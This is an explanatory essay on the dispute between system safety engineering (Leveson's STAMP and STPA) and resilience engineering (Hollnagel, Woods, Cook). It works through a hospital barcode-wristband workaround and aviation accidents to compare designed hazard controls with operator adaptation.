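# Designed hazard controls or operator adaptation: the dispute between system safety and resilience engineering

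## What the dispute is about

System safety and resilience engineering are two schools of thought about preventing accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, power plants, hospitals and large software services. System safety engineers identify hazards and design the whole system, including its people and organisations, to control them. Resilience engineers, whose field dates from the 2000s, study and support the capacity of people and organisations to adapt to surprise. The two schools disagree about how much of the work of keeping a system safe can be finished in advance by its designers, and how much will always fall to the people who run it. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the leading figure in system safety. The best-known resilience engineers are Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who both came to safety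 from psychology; Richard Cook, an anaesthetist; and Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error and an experienced pilot.

### A wristband that will not scan

A nurse on a hospital ward has to give a patient a dose of medicine that is due now. The procedure is to scan the barcode on the drug and then the one on the patient's wristband, but the wristband doesn't scan, even after the nurse smooths it out and tries again. Getting a new band would mean walking to a printer that may not be working. Somebody has stuck a spare copy of the patient's barcode to a clipboard at the nurses' station, so the nurse scans that instead. The system accepts it, and the patient gets the medicine on time.

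Scenes like this are common. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes staff who had to replace wristbands on admission and depended on printers that often failed. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) sorted clinicians' scanner workarounds into types and looked for the causes of each.

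The hospital bought the scanner because of a hazard, which in safety engineering means a state of a system that can lead to a loss. The hazard here is a patient receiving a drug prescribed for someone else. Leveson's 2026 paper on healthcare, *Safety-III*, explains that giving a patient the wrong medication is a hazard because it would cause harm in some cases, though not in all. Engineers work on hazards and not directly on accidents because an accident also depends on circumstances the designer can't control. In a similarly titled earlier paper, *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) gives the example of a chemical plant, whose designer can control whether chemicals escape but not whether the wind carries them to people. Similarly, a hospital can act to prevent drugs from going to the wrong bed even though it can't control which patients are allergic to them.

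A hazard control is anything in the design of equipment, procedures or organisation that removes a hazard, makes it rarer or limits its harm. The barcode check, for example, makes mix-ups rarer. According to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, the system compares the codes on the drug package and the wristband with the hospital's electronic prescriptions and raises an alert if they do not match.

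With the spare label, only half of that check remains. The computer still compares the drug with the prescriptions of the patient named on the label, but it can no longer confirm that this patient is the one in the bed. If the nurse takes the right drug and the right label to the wrong bed, no alert sounds and the record shows a normal scan. Using the label gives up some protection against the wrong drug, but waiting for a new wristband could delay the drug, which is also dangerous. Leveson lists two hazards for hospitals, that patients get a treatment that harms them and that they do not get the treatment they need, and she thinks healthcare is somewhat unusual in how often its hazards conflict in this way.

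The nurse is an operator, meaning a person who runs or supervises a system in use. Pilots, plant controllers, engineers on call for a software service and people who oversee AI systems are operators too. An adaptation is a change operators make in how they work to fit conditions that the design or procedure did not provide for. Starting rounds twenty minutes early because the printers are slow would be an adaptation by the nurses on this ward. Scanning the label on the clipboard is also a workaround, which is an adaptation that bypasses a prescribed step or a built-in control to get the work done. Whether an act is a workaround can depend on the reason for it. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* counted leaving an identity band unchecked as a workaround when the time needed for the check was an obstacle to giving the drug.

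Neither a system-safety engineer nor a resilience engineer would start by disciplining the nurse, but they would interpret the spare label differently. The system-safety engineer would see evidence of a design fault, in which the hazard control works only when conditions are good and the nurse's ingenuity keeps managers from noticing. This engineer would ask why the hospital uses wristbands that stop scanning, why a replacement takes longer than the dose can be delayed, and why the procedure offers no safe second way to confirm the patient's identity. The resilience engineer would see evidence of the skill that keeps the ward running. This engineer would expect bands, printers and networks to go on failing in ways nobody planned for, and would credit nurses with getting patients their medicine by working around the failures. The questions would then be how often wristbands fail, and what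 nurses do when one fails and no harm follows.

### Where the two schools came from

System safety grew out of American military aviation and missile programmes after the Second World War. According to Leveson, the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, with 8,547 deaths, and pilots got most of the blame. Many aeronautical engineers in industry doubted that the cause was so simple and argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft, as they did performance and structural strength.

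Ballistic missiles strengthened their case because missile accidents could not be blamed on a pilot. Four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Launches also often failed. The causes included inadequate requirements, construction errors, skipped procedural steps and managers who pressed on against the evidence because they were behind schedule. Repairing the deficiencies would have cost so much that the missile, built for at least ten years of service, went out of use in less than two. Engineers called the old approach "fly-fix-fly" because they waited for a crash, fixed its cause and flew again. This was unacceptable for missiles with nuclear warheads, where even one accident could be catastrophic. In 1966 the Department of Defense began to require a system-safety programme in every development or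 modification contract, which meant identifying hazards early and removing or controlling them before the design was final.

Resilience engineering grew partly out of the study of operators after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, and the operators, believing the valve was shut, cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core melted. In the years that followed, psychologists and engineers studied how control-room crews make sense of a plant in trouble and how the displays affect their ability to do so. Woods and Hollnagel both worked on such questions early in their careers.

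Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer at the Risø laboratory, influenced both schools. Hollnagel worked with him there. Leveson draws on Rasmussen's 1987 and 1990 papers for the principle that work should be designed so that people can see their errors at once and reverse them. She also relies on his 1997 paper, which describes how people seeking efficiency drift towards the boundary of safe operation, usually without knowing where it is. The founders of resilience engineering were also worried about this drift, and at their first meeting they discussed how to detect a drift into failure before anything breaks.

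That meeting was a symposium of fourteen senior researchers in Söderköping, Sweden. Abrahamsson (2013), in *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium*, dates it to 25–29 October 2004, while Woltjer, Johansson and Lundberg (2007), in *Proceedings of the Resilience Engineering Workshop*, put it in 2005. The earlier year is more likely because Abrahamsson gives exact dates. The symposium led to the book *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006), edited by Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson.

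The editors agreed on a good deal. Woltjer and colleagues recall that the new field began in dissatisfaction with the idea that reliable components make a safe system. Its founders wanted to treat safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how parts interact and can't be found by examining each part separately. Woods and Hollnagel, in *Prologue*, the opening pages of the 2006 book, complain that hindsight has nearly always dominated efforts to improve safety. The missile engineers had made much the same complaint about fly-fix-fly half a century earlier. Leveson and five co-authors contributed a chapter called "Engineering resilience into safety critical systems". The title already reflects her side of the later argument, that resilience is something engineers put into a system.

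The open break came after Hollnagel published *Safety-I and Safety-II* in 2014. He used "Safety-I" for what he took to be the prevailing approach, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong and people respond to accidents after they happen. His alternative, Safety-II, aims for as many things as possible to go right and starts from how everyday work succeeds. Leveson published a reply of more than a hundred pages in July 2020. Her main charge was that no engineer she knew practised Safety-I. She argued that Hollnagel had described workplace safety, the field concerned with falls, hard hats and workers who break rules. That field, she said, had separated from the engineering of safe products and systems around the 1930s. She agreed with him that workplace safety tends to blame the worker, but she called Safety-II "a giant step backward" for everyone else. She named her own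 approach Safety-III. It extends the missile engineers' methods with an accident model called STAMP. In 2026 she restated her case as it applies to hospitals.

Leveson's 2020 paper has a narrower target than its tone suggests. She chose to work only from Hollnagel's own writings, essentially two of his books, so her objections do not automatically apply to Woods, Cook or Dekker.

### What they share, and where they part

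Both schools reject "human error" and "root cause", the single event that supposedly set off an accident, as explanations of accidents. Their dispute does not come from engineers distrusting people or psychologists distrusting engineering. Leveson writes that there is no such thing as a root cause, and she cites Dekker with approval for the principle that investigators should find out why an action made sense to the person who took it. She also says that engineers keep people in systems because people are flexible and can deal with events that nobody specified, and that engineers count on operators not to follow a procedure blindly when it is unsafe.

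Leveson also does not think foresight can be complete. She wrote in 2020 that in 40 years she had never met an engineer who believed that everything can be foreseen and prevented. Hollnagel does not propose scrapping hazard controls. Leveson notes, with some irritation, that after 200 pages of criticism he recommends keeping the existing practices and adding the study of what goes right.

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, tried to describe the remaining disagreement in 2020 on his blog, Surfing Complexity, after listening to Leveson at an MIT workshop. As he understood her, Leveson holds that the design should make the system safe, and that an accident means the design left some hazard without an effective control. On this view, if safety depends on operators adapting, the designers have not done their job, and the dependence is itself dangerous. Many resilience engineers hold that a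 design is always incomplete, so operators have to adapt to fill its gaps. These adaptations usually help and occasionally contribute to an incident, but investigators tend to see the harmful ones because they arrive only after incidents. In their view, depending on adaptation is therefore unavoidable, whether or not it is dangerous. Hochstein thought the milder forms of the two views were compatible.

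His summary is fair, but two of its phrases need care. The first, that accidents are "invariably attributable to design errors", is Hochstein's wording. Leveson's phrase is "inadequate control over hazards", and she uses "design" to cover procedures, protocols, policies and organisational structure as well as equipment. She also counts management and regulation as hazard controls. At the bedside, then, she would not be blaming the scanner's engineers, since the inadequate control might lie in the wristband contract, printer maintenance, ward staffing, or a rule that requires nurses to scan the band but does not cover what to do when it will not scan.

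This makes her position much less crude than "blame the designer", but also harder to refute. If everything people arrange on purpose counts as design, almost any accident can count afterwards as a failure to control some hazard. The resilience engineer's reply that the design was incomplete then begins to sound like the same diagnosis. The two schools still give a hospital different advice about the next wristband. Leveson would have specialists look for the hazard beforehand, together with the nurses, and redesign the ward's arrangements around it. A resilience engineer would expect that redesign to have its own gaps and put more effort into learning how nurses cope with them.

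The second phrase is that depending on adaptation is dangerous. Leveson uses the words "the most dangerous approach" to describe designers waiting until a system is in use and then expecting its operators to deal with the hazards. She accepts adaptation if the system gives operators the information to recognise a hazardous state in time and some means of getting out of it. The nurse with the clipboard can get the dose out on time, but nothing in the equipment would reveal a mistake about who is in the bed.

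Hochstein thought the disagreement was essentially about prediction. He cited the appendix of Leveson's 2020 paper, which says of engineered systems that "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior". Leveson was distinguishing systems that people design, in which she includes aircraft and a company's management structure, from systems that nobody designed, such as the weather. A hospital ward is hard to classify this way, because people designed its scanners, procedures and staffing rules but not the label on the clipboard. An analyst who knew that wristbands smudge and that the printer is unreliable might well have predicted that nurses would start keeping spare labels, and the hospital could then have designed for it. If even careful analysts miss most responses of this kind, the ward will continue to depend on adaptations that nobody predicted.

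## The system-safety position

Leveson argues for redesigning the ward instead of relying on its nurses' ingenuity. She begins by asking what kind of property safety is. She thinks people often confuse it with reliability and so fix the wrong things.

### Safety and reliability

A part is reliable if it does its specified job for a specified time under specified conditions. Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. A system can have either property without the other. A car that won't start in the driveway, for example, is unreliable but does no harm. Leveson uses the example of a gun to show that safety depends on the surroundings, since a gun works equally well in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but is more dangerous to fire in the mall.

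Engineers could once treat reliability as a rough substitute for safety because most accidents involved a broken part. Leveson argues that this stopped being true as systems became more complex and used more software. One of her main examples is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain in 1993. Pilots reverse the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft after touchdown, but doing so in the air would be dangerous. The designers had therefore written software that blocked reverse thrust until signals such as wheel speed and weight on the wheels showed that the aircraft had landed. At Warsaw, the wheels skimmed over the water on the runway and the signals did not come. The crew could not slow the aircraft in time, and it ran off the end of the runway into a mound. Leveson and Thomas (2018) conclude in *STPA Handbook* that no component of the aircraft failed. The software met its requirements,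 but the requirements did not allow for the conditions on that runway.

The handbook, which Leveson wrote with her MIT colleague John Thomas, has several cases like this. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. They gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it into the software requirements, so the software shut down the descent engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. Such cases establish that a system can be lost when every part has met its specification, but a few chosen examples can't show how common these accidents are.

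Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine the estimates. This works if the parts affect one another only in simple, known ways. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The designers had provided fans and valves to clear any smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them.

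On the ward, a more reliable scanner would not have helped the nurse with the clipboard. It would have read the spare label perfectly.

### The control loop

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In this model, losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, which can result from a broken part, but also from a wrong requirement or a message that arrives too late. Engineers using STAMP try to enforce constraints on what the system does, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.

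The basic unit of the model is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, acts on a process, for example by braking an aircraft or giving a patient a drug. Feedback from the process lets the controller update its process model, which is what a person believes about the current state of the process or what a computer has stored about it. The controller chooses its next action based on that model, so if the model is wrong, an action that makes sense under it can be dangerous.

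When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, its two controllers, the software and the pilots, both had wrong models of the aircraft's state. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not trip. The software therefore treated the aircraft as airborne and kept the thrust reversers shut. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

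Leveson and Thomas give four ways feedback can leave a controller with a wrong model: the feedback may be false, the controller may misread or ignore true feedback, the feedback may come late or never, or the designers may not have provided it. Missing feedback explains why pilots at the University of Graz in Austria kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator, although identical pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. Stronger pedals or better-trained pilots would have dealt with the symptom but not the missing feedback.

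The same loop applies to people who never touch the process themselves. Air traffic controllers direct pilots and watch what the aircraft do. Ward managers control nursing work through staffing and procedures, and learn about it from records and complaints. Regulators control hospitals through rules and certification, and hospitals send them reports. Leveson calls this arrangement a control structure, in which each level sets constraints on the one below. *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025) includes a diagram of one for medical software, from patients' symptoms and treatment up through software updates and error reports to certification and regulation. People in a control structure can disobey the level above. Pilots, for example, can refuse an instruction from air traffic control if following it would endanger the flight. The analyst has to consider both such refusals and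 cases where pilots follow an unsafe instruction.

Controllers higher up can have wrong models too, sometimes because of their own actions. Leveson describes schemes in some industries that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Reported incidents fell, but serious accidents increased. Workers had hidden the minor incidents, so nobody investigated them or removed their causes. The schemes had cut off the feedback that managers needed to make work safer.

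### Which controls come first

Leveson ranks hazard controls by how much protection they can guarantee. Her example is the tubing that carries medicine, oxygen and liquid food to hospital patients. If all the connectors fit one another, somebody will eventually attach a tube to the wrong line.

The best control is to eliminate the hazard by giving each kind of tube a connector that does not fit the others. A tired nurse in a dark room then cannot make the wrong connection, regardless of training or staffing. Aircraft builders do the same with wiring, using male and female connectors so that mechanics cannot join the wrong ends.

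If eliminating the hazard is impossible or has unacceptable drawbacks, the next choice is to make it rarer. A hospital could require nurses to trace every line back to its source before connecting it. Leveson expects policies like this to prevent some misconnections but probably not all. The remaining controls apply once the hazard has occurred. The hospital can try to prevent a loss by providing a way to detect and undo a wrong connection before it causes serious harm. If that fails, it can limit the harm, for instance by having an emergency team close by. Leveson groups these last two controls as reducing the impact and ranks them last.

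Designers can use more than one control from the ranking. She thinks the safest solution is usually to prevent the hazard as far as possible and also provide a way to reverse it. Hospitals that build rooms with controlled air pressure to contain infection may still need staff to wear masks and gowns, because the two measures deal with different causes.

The barcode check can only make mix-ups rarer, and only if nurses use it as its designers intended. Nobody has found an equivalent of the dissimilar connector for tablets, because any patient can swallow any tablet. Most of the useful measures against the wristband problem therefore have to come from below the top of Leveson's list, where protection depends more on what people do.

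### STPA on a hospital ward

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method based on STAMP for finding, before a loss, where a system needs controls. CAST is its counterpart for losses that have already happened. *Safety in Hospital Medication Administration Applying STAMP Processes* (Baker, 2022), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, applies STPA to hospital medication. A much smaller, invented analysis of the ward with the unreliable wristbands will illustrate the four steps into which Leveson and Thomas divide the method.

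The analyst begins by asking the people with a stake in the ward which losses they will not accept. Here one is enough: a patient dies or is injured. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to it. A hazard has to describe the whole system, so "the scanner breaks" does not qualify, although it may turn out to be a cause of one. This ward has at least two hazards:

- A patient receives a drug prescribed for someone else.
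- A patient does not receive a prescribed drug while it is needed.

Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint. Patients must receive only the drugs prescribed for them, and must receive them in time. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for the case where prevention fails. If a patient does get someone else's drug, staff must find out and act before it does serious harm.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. The nurse controls the patient's treatment by giving drugs, and gets feedback from the wristband, what the patient says and any reaction to the drug. The barcode software receives the scans and can send the nurse an alert. The ward manager sets procedures and staffing, and sees the scan records. Above the manager are the executives who buy wristbands and printers, and the regulators who inspect the hospital. The drawing alone can expose a flaw. On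 this ward, the executives decide which wristbands to buy, but the drawing shows no way for them to learn when wristbands fail.

The third step is to ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. STPA has four categories for this, shown in the table for the nurse's action of giving a drug.

| How the action is unsafe | Example on the ward | Hazard it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The nurse gives no antibiotic to a patient who needs it | Patient does not receive a needed drug |
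| Given when unsafe | The nurse gives a patient a drug prescribed for someone else | Patient receives someone else's drug |
| Wrong time or order | The nurse gives the antibiotic hours after the patient needed it | Patient does not receive a needed drug in time |
| Wrong duration | The nurse leaves a drip running after the prescribed amount has gone in | None on the list |

The drip delivers the right drug to the right patient and started on time, so neither hazard covers it. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe action without a matching hazard as a sign that the hazard list may be incomplete. The analyst would add a third hazard, that a patient receives more or less of a drug than the doctor prescribed.

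Each example in the table includes the circumstances that make the action unsafe, because giving a drug is usually the right thing to do. The examples leave out what the nurse believed, because a description such as "The nurse gives the drug after mistaking one patient for another" would build in a single explanation, and the analyst might then overlook others. Leveson and Thomas say that their four categories of unsafe action are provably complete, but an analyst can still fail to think of the circumstances in which an unsafe action would occur.

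The fourth step provides explanations in the form of causal scenarios. In one scenario for the second row, a wristband will not scan, the printer is out of order and a dose is due. The nurse believes the patient in the bed is Mr Adams, so she brings his drug and scans his spare label from the clipboard. The software finds a match. But Mr Adams moved to another bed that morning, and the man in front of her is Mr Brown. The nurse's model of the situation is wrong, and scanning a spare label cannot correct it. The ward manager's model is also wrong. According to the records, nurses are scanning every patient correctly, so the manager sees no reason to ask for better wristbands.

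An analyst would also look for scenarios in which the nurse acts correctly but the action has no effect, such as when a blocked line keeps the drug from reaching the patient. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) presents a newer way to build the scenarios. Thomas says the method has undergone eight years of testing. The earlier steps remain the same.

The scenario leads to constraints on the design. The software must not record a patient as identified unless the evidence came from the patient in the bed. When a wristband will not scan, the nurse must have another way to confirm identity that is quick enough for the dose to be on time. The manager must receive reports of failed wristbands. At this stage the analyst would leave open whether the hospital should use a second band, a portable printer or a photograph in the patient's record, because Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a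 solution too early can hide better ones. Considering both hazards together also rules out simply throwing away the spare labels. Nurses could no longer scan the wrong person's label, but more patients would get their medicine late.

To write this scenario, the analyst had to know about the clipboard. Leveson argues that engineers can identify hazardous behaviour without studying all of everyday work. If a valve left open after maintenance is a hazard, she says, engineers know that either the operator must always close it or they must redesign the system so that an open valve does no harm. They don't need to know how workers do the rest of the maintenance. Her argument is convincing for the first step of STPA, where the analyst names the hazard, but less so for the fourth, where the analyst has to explain why somebody would leave the valve open, because the answer may lie in the rest of the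 job. Leveson would have specialists do this work with the nurses, so how well STPA works in a hospital will depend partly on whether nurses are willing to tell the specialists about the clipboard.

### What Leveson expects of people

STPA examines people and software with the same four categories, but Leveson argues that people should not behave like software, because they are kept in the system to handle what nobody specified. If engineers could write procedures for an operator's job and wanted them followed strictly, she writes, they would automate the job.

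Hollnagel uses the term "performance variability" for the way people adjust their work from one occasion to the next. Leveson agrees that this variation is necessary and says people usually have very good reasons for it. She considers it a safety concern only when it goes outside safe limits. A nurse can visit patients in a different order every morning without creating a hazard, as long as each gets the right drug in time.

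She says designers should arrange the work so that ordinary variation is harmless and staff don't have to choose between safety and getting the job done. They should also keep the system safe when somebody does go outside the limits. Neither task necessarily means forbidding anything. If a doctor enters what looks like a lethal dose in an electronic prescribing system, the software can prompt the doctor to confirm it and leave the decision with the doctor.

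Leveson sometimes wants designers to restrict what people can do. Hollnagel argues that constraining performance variability is the wrong way to prevent failures, because it would also affect the outcomes people want. Leveson accepts this drawback but thinks the constraint is sometimes justified. Airlines require pilots to lock the cockpit door against attackers. In the Germanwings crash of 2015, the co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. She still defends the locked door, arguing that such cases are much less likely than attacks from the cabin. She defends procedures in a similar way. A pilot with twenty seconds left before a crash has no time to reason from first principles, so airlines train pilots in what to do and rely on their judgement if the procedure does not work.

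Leveson defines resilience as the ability of the whole system to stay within its safety constraints when something unplanned happens. The system includes the equipment and the organisation as well as the staff. Hospitals have backup generators because it would be unrealistic to expect doctors and nurses to adapt to working without power. She concedes that designers can't give operators unlimited information or unlimited means of intervening, so resilience will always have limits.

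### Relying on adaptation when the hazard is known

It is easiest to argue that relying on operators to adapt is a design failure when the designers already know about the hazard. Operators depend on the design for the information and the means of recovery they need. On a ward, success also depends on who is working. An agency nurse on her first night shift may not know about the clipboard, or that Mr Adams has moved.

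Successful adaptation can also be misleading. Leveson says that when people skip a step to save time and nothing bad happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe, even though the risk has not changed. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that operators used hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. The causes included a design flaw and gradual changes in how the operators worked. Similarly, a long run of uneventful doses from the clipboard would show that the nurses had coped with the conditions they had met so far, but it would be weak evidence that the spare labels are safe.

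This is a good argument for looking for a better control, but it does not follow that hospitals can always afford one. Leveson acknowledges that universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient than dissimilar ones, but replies that the remaining accidents may cost more in the long run than the new connectors would. In a New York Times column summarised by MIT News, Baker similarly argues that hospital administrators sometimes economise on safety measures even though improving safety is cheaper in the long run, because it saves on costs such as defending malpractice suits.

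A plastic connector could plausibly pay for itself by reducing lawsuits, but not every hazard control can. A hospital could make mix-ups much rarer by giving every patient a separate room and a dedicated nurse, but this would cost far more than it saved on lawsuits. Even when a control would pay for itself, the department that buys the connectors may not be the one that saves money from preventing injuries.

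Leveson's own ranking allows for this. It lets designers settle for making a hazard rarer when eliminating it would require unacceptable tradeoffs, which leaves part of the protection to the people doing the work. Her method recommends this, so she can't consistently call every such case a design failure. Her objection makes more sense as a complaint about unplanned reliance. Suppose a hospital knows that some wristbands will fail, gives nurses a second way to identify the patient, allows time for it and tracks how often they need it. That hospital has designed for its reliance on nurses, whereas the managers of the ward with the clipboard don't know that they rely on theirs just as much.

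Money would not resolve cases where hazards conflict, as they often do in healthcare. For these cases, Leveson advises giving caregivers as much information and help with the decision as possible. She is recommending well-supported human judgement as the control, and a resilience engineer would seem to have little reason to object. Leveson would add that somebody has to design the support before the caregiver needs it.

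A harder problem for Leveson's position is that hazard controls can prevent useful adaptations. The Warsaw pilots were trying to do the right thing, and software meant to control a known hazard stopped them. Leveson acknowledges that interlocks, which are devices that block an action under set conditions, may also block actions that designers would want. Saving an aircraft, for example, may require doing something that damages it. She counts the Warsaw accident as a design error, and with hindsight it was one. But it means that designers have to consider what a control will stop operators from doing, as well as the hazard it controls.

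Other controls leave operators free to act but take up their time. Leveson describes large city hospitals that moved increasingly complex procedures to outpatient units, where they cost less. To counter the added risk, the hospitals introduced staffing ratios, pauses for checks before procedures, and many overlapping checklists. Doctors and nurses often waived these controls to keep up with the flow of patients. She would call this poor design, because it made safety compete with productivity. But the hospitals had recognised the risk and acted on it, and the units still ended up depending on busy staff to judge which checks they could skip, which another checklist would not have changed.

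## The resilience-engineering position

Resilience engineers would not be surprised that staff in those outpatient units skip some of the checks. They think no hospital can write down everything its staff need to do, so the staff must work out the rest as they go, and patients are mostly safe because the staff do this well. The chapter *Resilience Engineering* in the second edition of *Behind Human Error* describes accidents as breakdowns in the adaptations that people need to cope with real conditions. Hollnagel, Cook, Woods and Dekker all hold versions of this view but emphasise different parts of it.

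### Imagined work and real work

Hollnagel distinguishes work-as-imagined, the work that designers and managers suppose takes place, from work-as-done, the work that actually takes place. He gives an example from Denmark in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), an interview for an American patient-safety website. Health managers there bought an expensive computer system and dismissed nearly all the secretaries because they expected doctors to dictate their notes into it. The system did not work as promised, and about two years later they had to hire many secretaries back. Hollnagel says that everyone, not only managers, knows how their own work gets done but imagines how other people do theirs.

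Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, argue that better instructions can't close the gap. Some clinical guidelines for common complaints such as asthma run to fifty pages or more. An emergency doctor who read and applied all of one for every patient with asthma would have almost no time to treat anyone. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force. Hollnagel calls such systems intractable, meaning they change before anyone can finish describing them.

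The three think some workplaces, including those in aviation, mining and manufacturing, need little adjustment from workers. An airline can cancel a flight in bad weather, but a hospital often can't put off treating a patient. Their case for adaptation is therefore strongest in hospitals and weaker in aviation, where Leveson gets many of her examples.

People who adjust their work are usually short of something, most often time. Hollnagel calls the resulting choice the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. A nurse who scans the spare label is being efficient, while one who goes to print a new wristband is being thorough but may give the next patient's medicine late. Hollnagel told PSNet that taking the time to be thorough now can also make people more efficient later. For example, a manager who spent a morning finding out why wristbands smudge might save the nurses hundreds of walks to the printer.

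People can adjust only approximately because their time and information are limited. Hollnagel and colleagues think that these adjustments nearly always turn out well but occasionally combine to cause harm, so performance variability is the source of both success and failure. Hollnagel says that things happen in basically the same way regardless of the outcome. Leveson finds this statement baffling and points out that forgetting to turn off a tap can flood a kitchen but can't give a car a flat tyre. She also complains that Hollnagel's books contain almost no examples to explain what he means.

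The clipboard is an example. On most days the nurse scans Mr Adams's spare label and Mr Adams is in the bed. On the day of the mix-up she does the same thing for the same reasons, but he has moved. An investigator would find nothing unusual in her conduct that day. Not all accidents are like this. Parts break, and Hollnagel and colleagues accept that people can deal with most adverse events in familiar ways.

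Safety-II builds on this idea. Hollnagel and his co-authors define it as a system's ability to function as required under varying conditions, so that as many everyday activities as possible turn out acceptably. If one procedure in 10,000 goes wrong, they argue, safety managers study that one and ignore the 9,999 that go right. This is a reason to study ordinary work, but they also claim that organizations can demonstrate improvement by measuring safety by its successes. Anyone who knows the total and the number of failures can already work out the number of successes, so the measure would add information only if it graded them, for example by separating the doses that nurses gave comfortably on time from those they barely managed.

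Leveson objects that "going right" covers too much. A chemical plant can meet its production quota and release toxic chemicals on the same day, so meeting the quota more often does not mean fewer releases. Hollnagel and colleagues write that their definition resolves the possible conflict between safety and productivity, but it does so only by counting both as success. Staff in a busy outpatient unit still have to choose between treating another patient and finishing the checks on the current one.

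In his 2017 book *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel names four potentials an organisation needs: to respond to what happens, to monitor what could soon become a problem, to learn from experience, and to anticipate changes further ahead. The ward can respond to a failed wristband if nurses have another way to confirm the patient's identity. It can monitor the problem if somebody tracks how often bands fail. Staff can learn by telling one another which bands smudge, and the manager can anticipate trouble by asking, before the hospital buys a new supplier's bands, how they will perform. The analyst who applied STPA to this ward also asked for the first two, but derived them from named hazards. Hollnagel wants an organisation to have all four ready for whatever happens.

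### Systems that are always partly broken

Cook's best-known work, *How Complex Systems Fail*, is a list of 18 short statements. It dates from 1998 and originally fitted on two pages of card, as Woods and two other colleagues recall in Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook*. Cook writes that complex systems always run in a degraded mode. On any shift, for example, a hospital ward might have a broken printer, a nurse who started yesterday and a drug chart in an old format. Each flaw is too small to cause a disaster alone, new ones appear as people fix the old, and removing them all would cost too much. The ward keeps working because it has backups and because its staff make it work.

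Cook credits designed controls with blocking most failures early. He writes that practitioners, his word for operators, usually block the ones that get further. They have to do this while also producing whatever the system is for, and he thinks outsiders rarely notice that they are doing both jobs. Outsiders emphasise production when all is well and defence after an accident.

Cook lists several ways in which practitioners adapt a system: they shield its vulnerable parts, move resources to where they expect demand, prepare ways to retreat or recover, and watch for early changes in performance. A senior nurse might assign two patients with the same surname to different nurses, put the most experienced nurse with the sickest patients, keep an antidote within reach, and check on a patient soon after a first dose. Unlike using the spare label, none of these steps bypasses a control, so the spare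 label is a poor example of most of what he means by adaptation.

In 1992, Cook was studying new technology in operating rooms when he was called to one where a computerised infusion device was delivering a drug although it appeared to be switched off. According to Adaptive Capacity Labs, the anaesthesia team had acted quickly, and by the time Cook's group arrived the drug was running into a rubbish bin instead of the patient. Over the next 48 hours Cook built equipment to find out what the device was doing, and the results showed many design problems. The team's adaptation had protected that patient, but protecting later patients required a better device.

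Cook was nevertheless more sceptical than Leveson about what design can achieve. He calls systems such as healthcare and transport irreducibly hazardous, and warns that technology that removes small, frequent failures can introduce rare, large ones that are hard to foresee. Irreducible hazard is plausible for a hospital as a whole but not for every hazard in it, since connectors that don't fit one another eliminate the hazard of joining the wrong tubes. Cook also offers almost no evidence in the essay, so readers have to test its 18 statements against cases from elsewhere.

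Cook also differs from Hollnagel in that he writes freely of flaws and failures. Hollnagel and colleagues think it meaningless to sort people and organisations into parts that work and parts that have failed.

### When the spare capacity runs out

Woods distinguishes robustness from graceful extensibility. A robust system copes with the kinds of trouble its designers foresaw. Graceful extensibility is the capacity to adapt when events go beyond what anyone planned for, and to keep working, perhaps less well, instead of collapsing. Backup generators make a hospital robust against a power cut, but they don't help a ward that loses its computer network on a night when two nurses are ill and the emergency department sends up six patients at once.

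Hochstein's blog list *Traditional versus resilience engineering views* includes the same contrast. It also contrasts building an accurate model of a system with repairing the errors that any such model will contain.

Suppose that a ward's four nurses can each give ten doses an hour and that 32 doses are due this hour, which leaves spare capacity for eight more. If dealing with a failed wristband takes as long as giving a dose, the nurses can handle eight failures without giving any medicine late. A manager who looked only at late doses would see no difference between an hour with no failures and an hour with eight. A ninth failure exceeds that capacity, and doses start to run late. If one nurse has to accompany a patient to intensive care, the other three can give only 30 doses, so the ward falls behind even if no wristband fails. The late doses then add to the next hour's work.

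Resilience engineers call a system brittle if it breaks down suddenly at its limit. Cook describes this limit as the point where performance starts to deteriorate, becomes difficult to predict, or is hard to recover. He thinks operators need experience of the limit to know when they are getting close to it.

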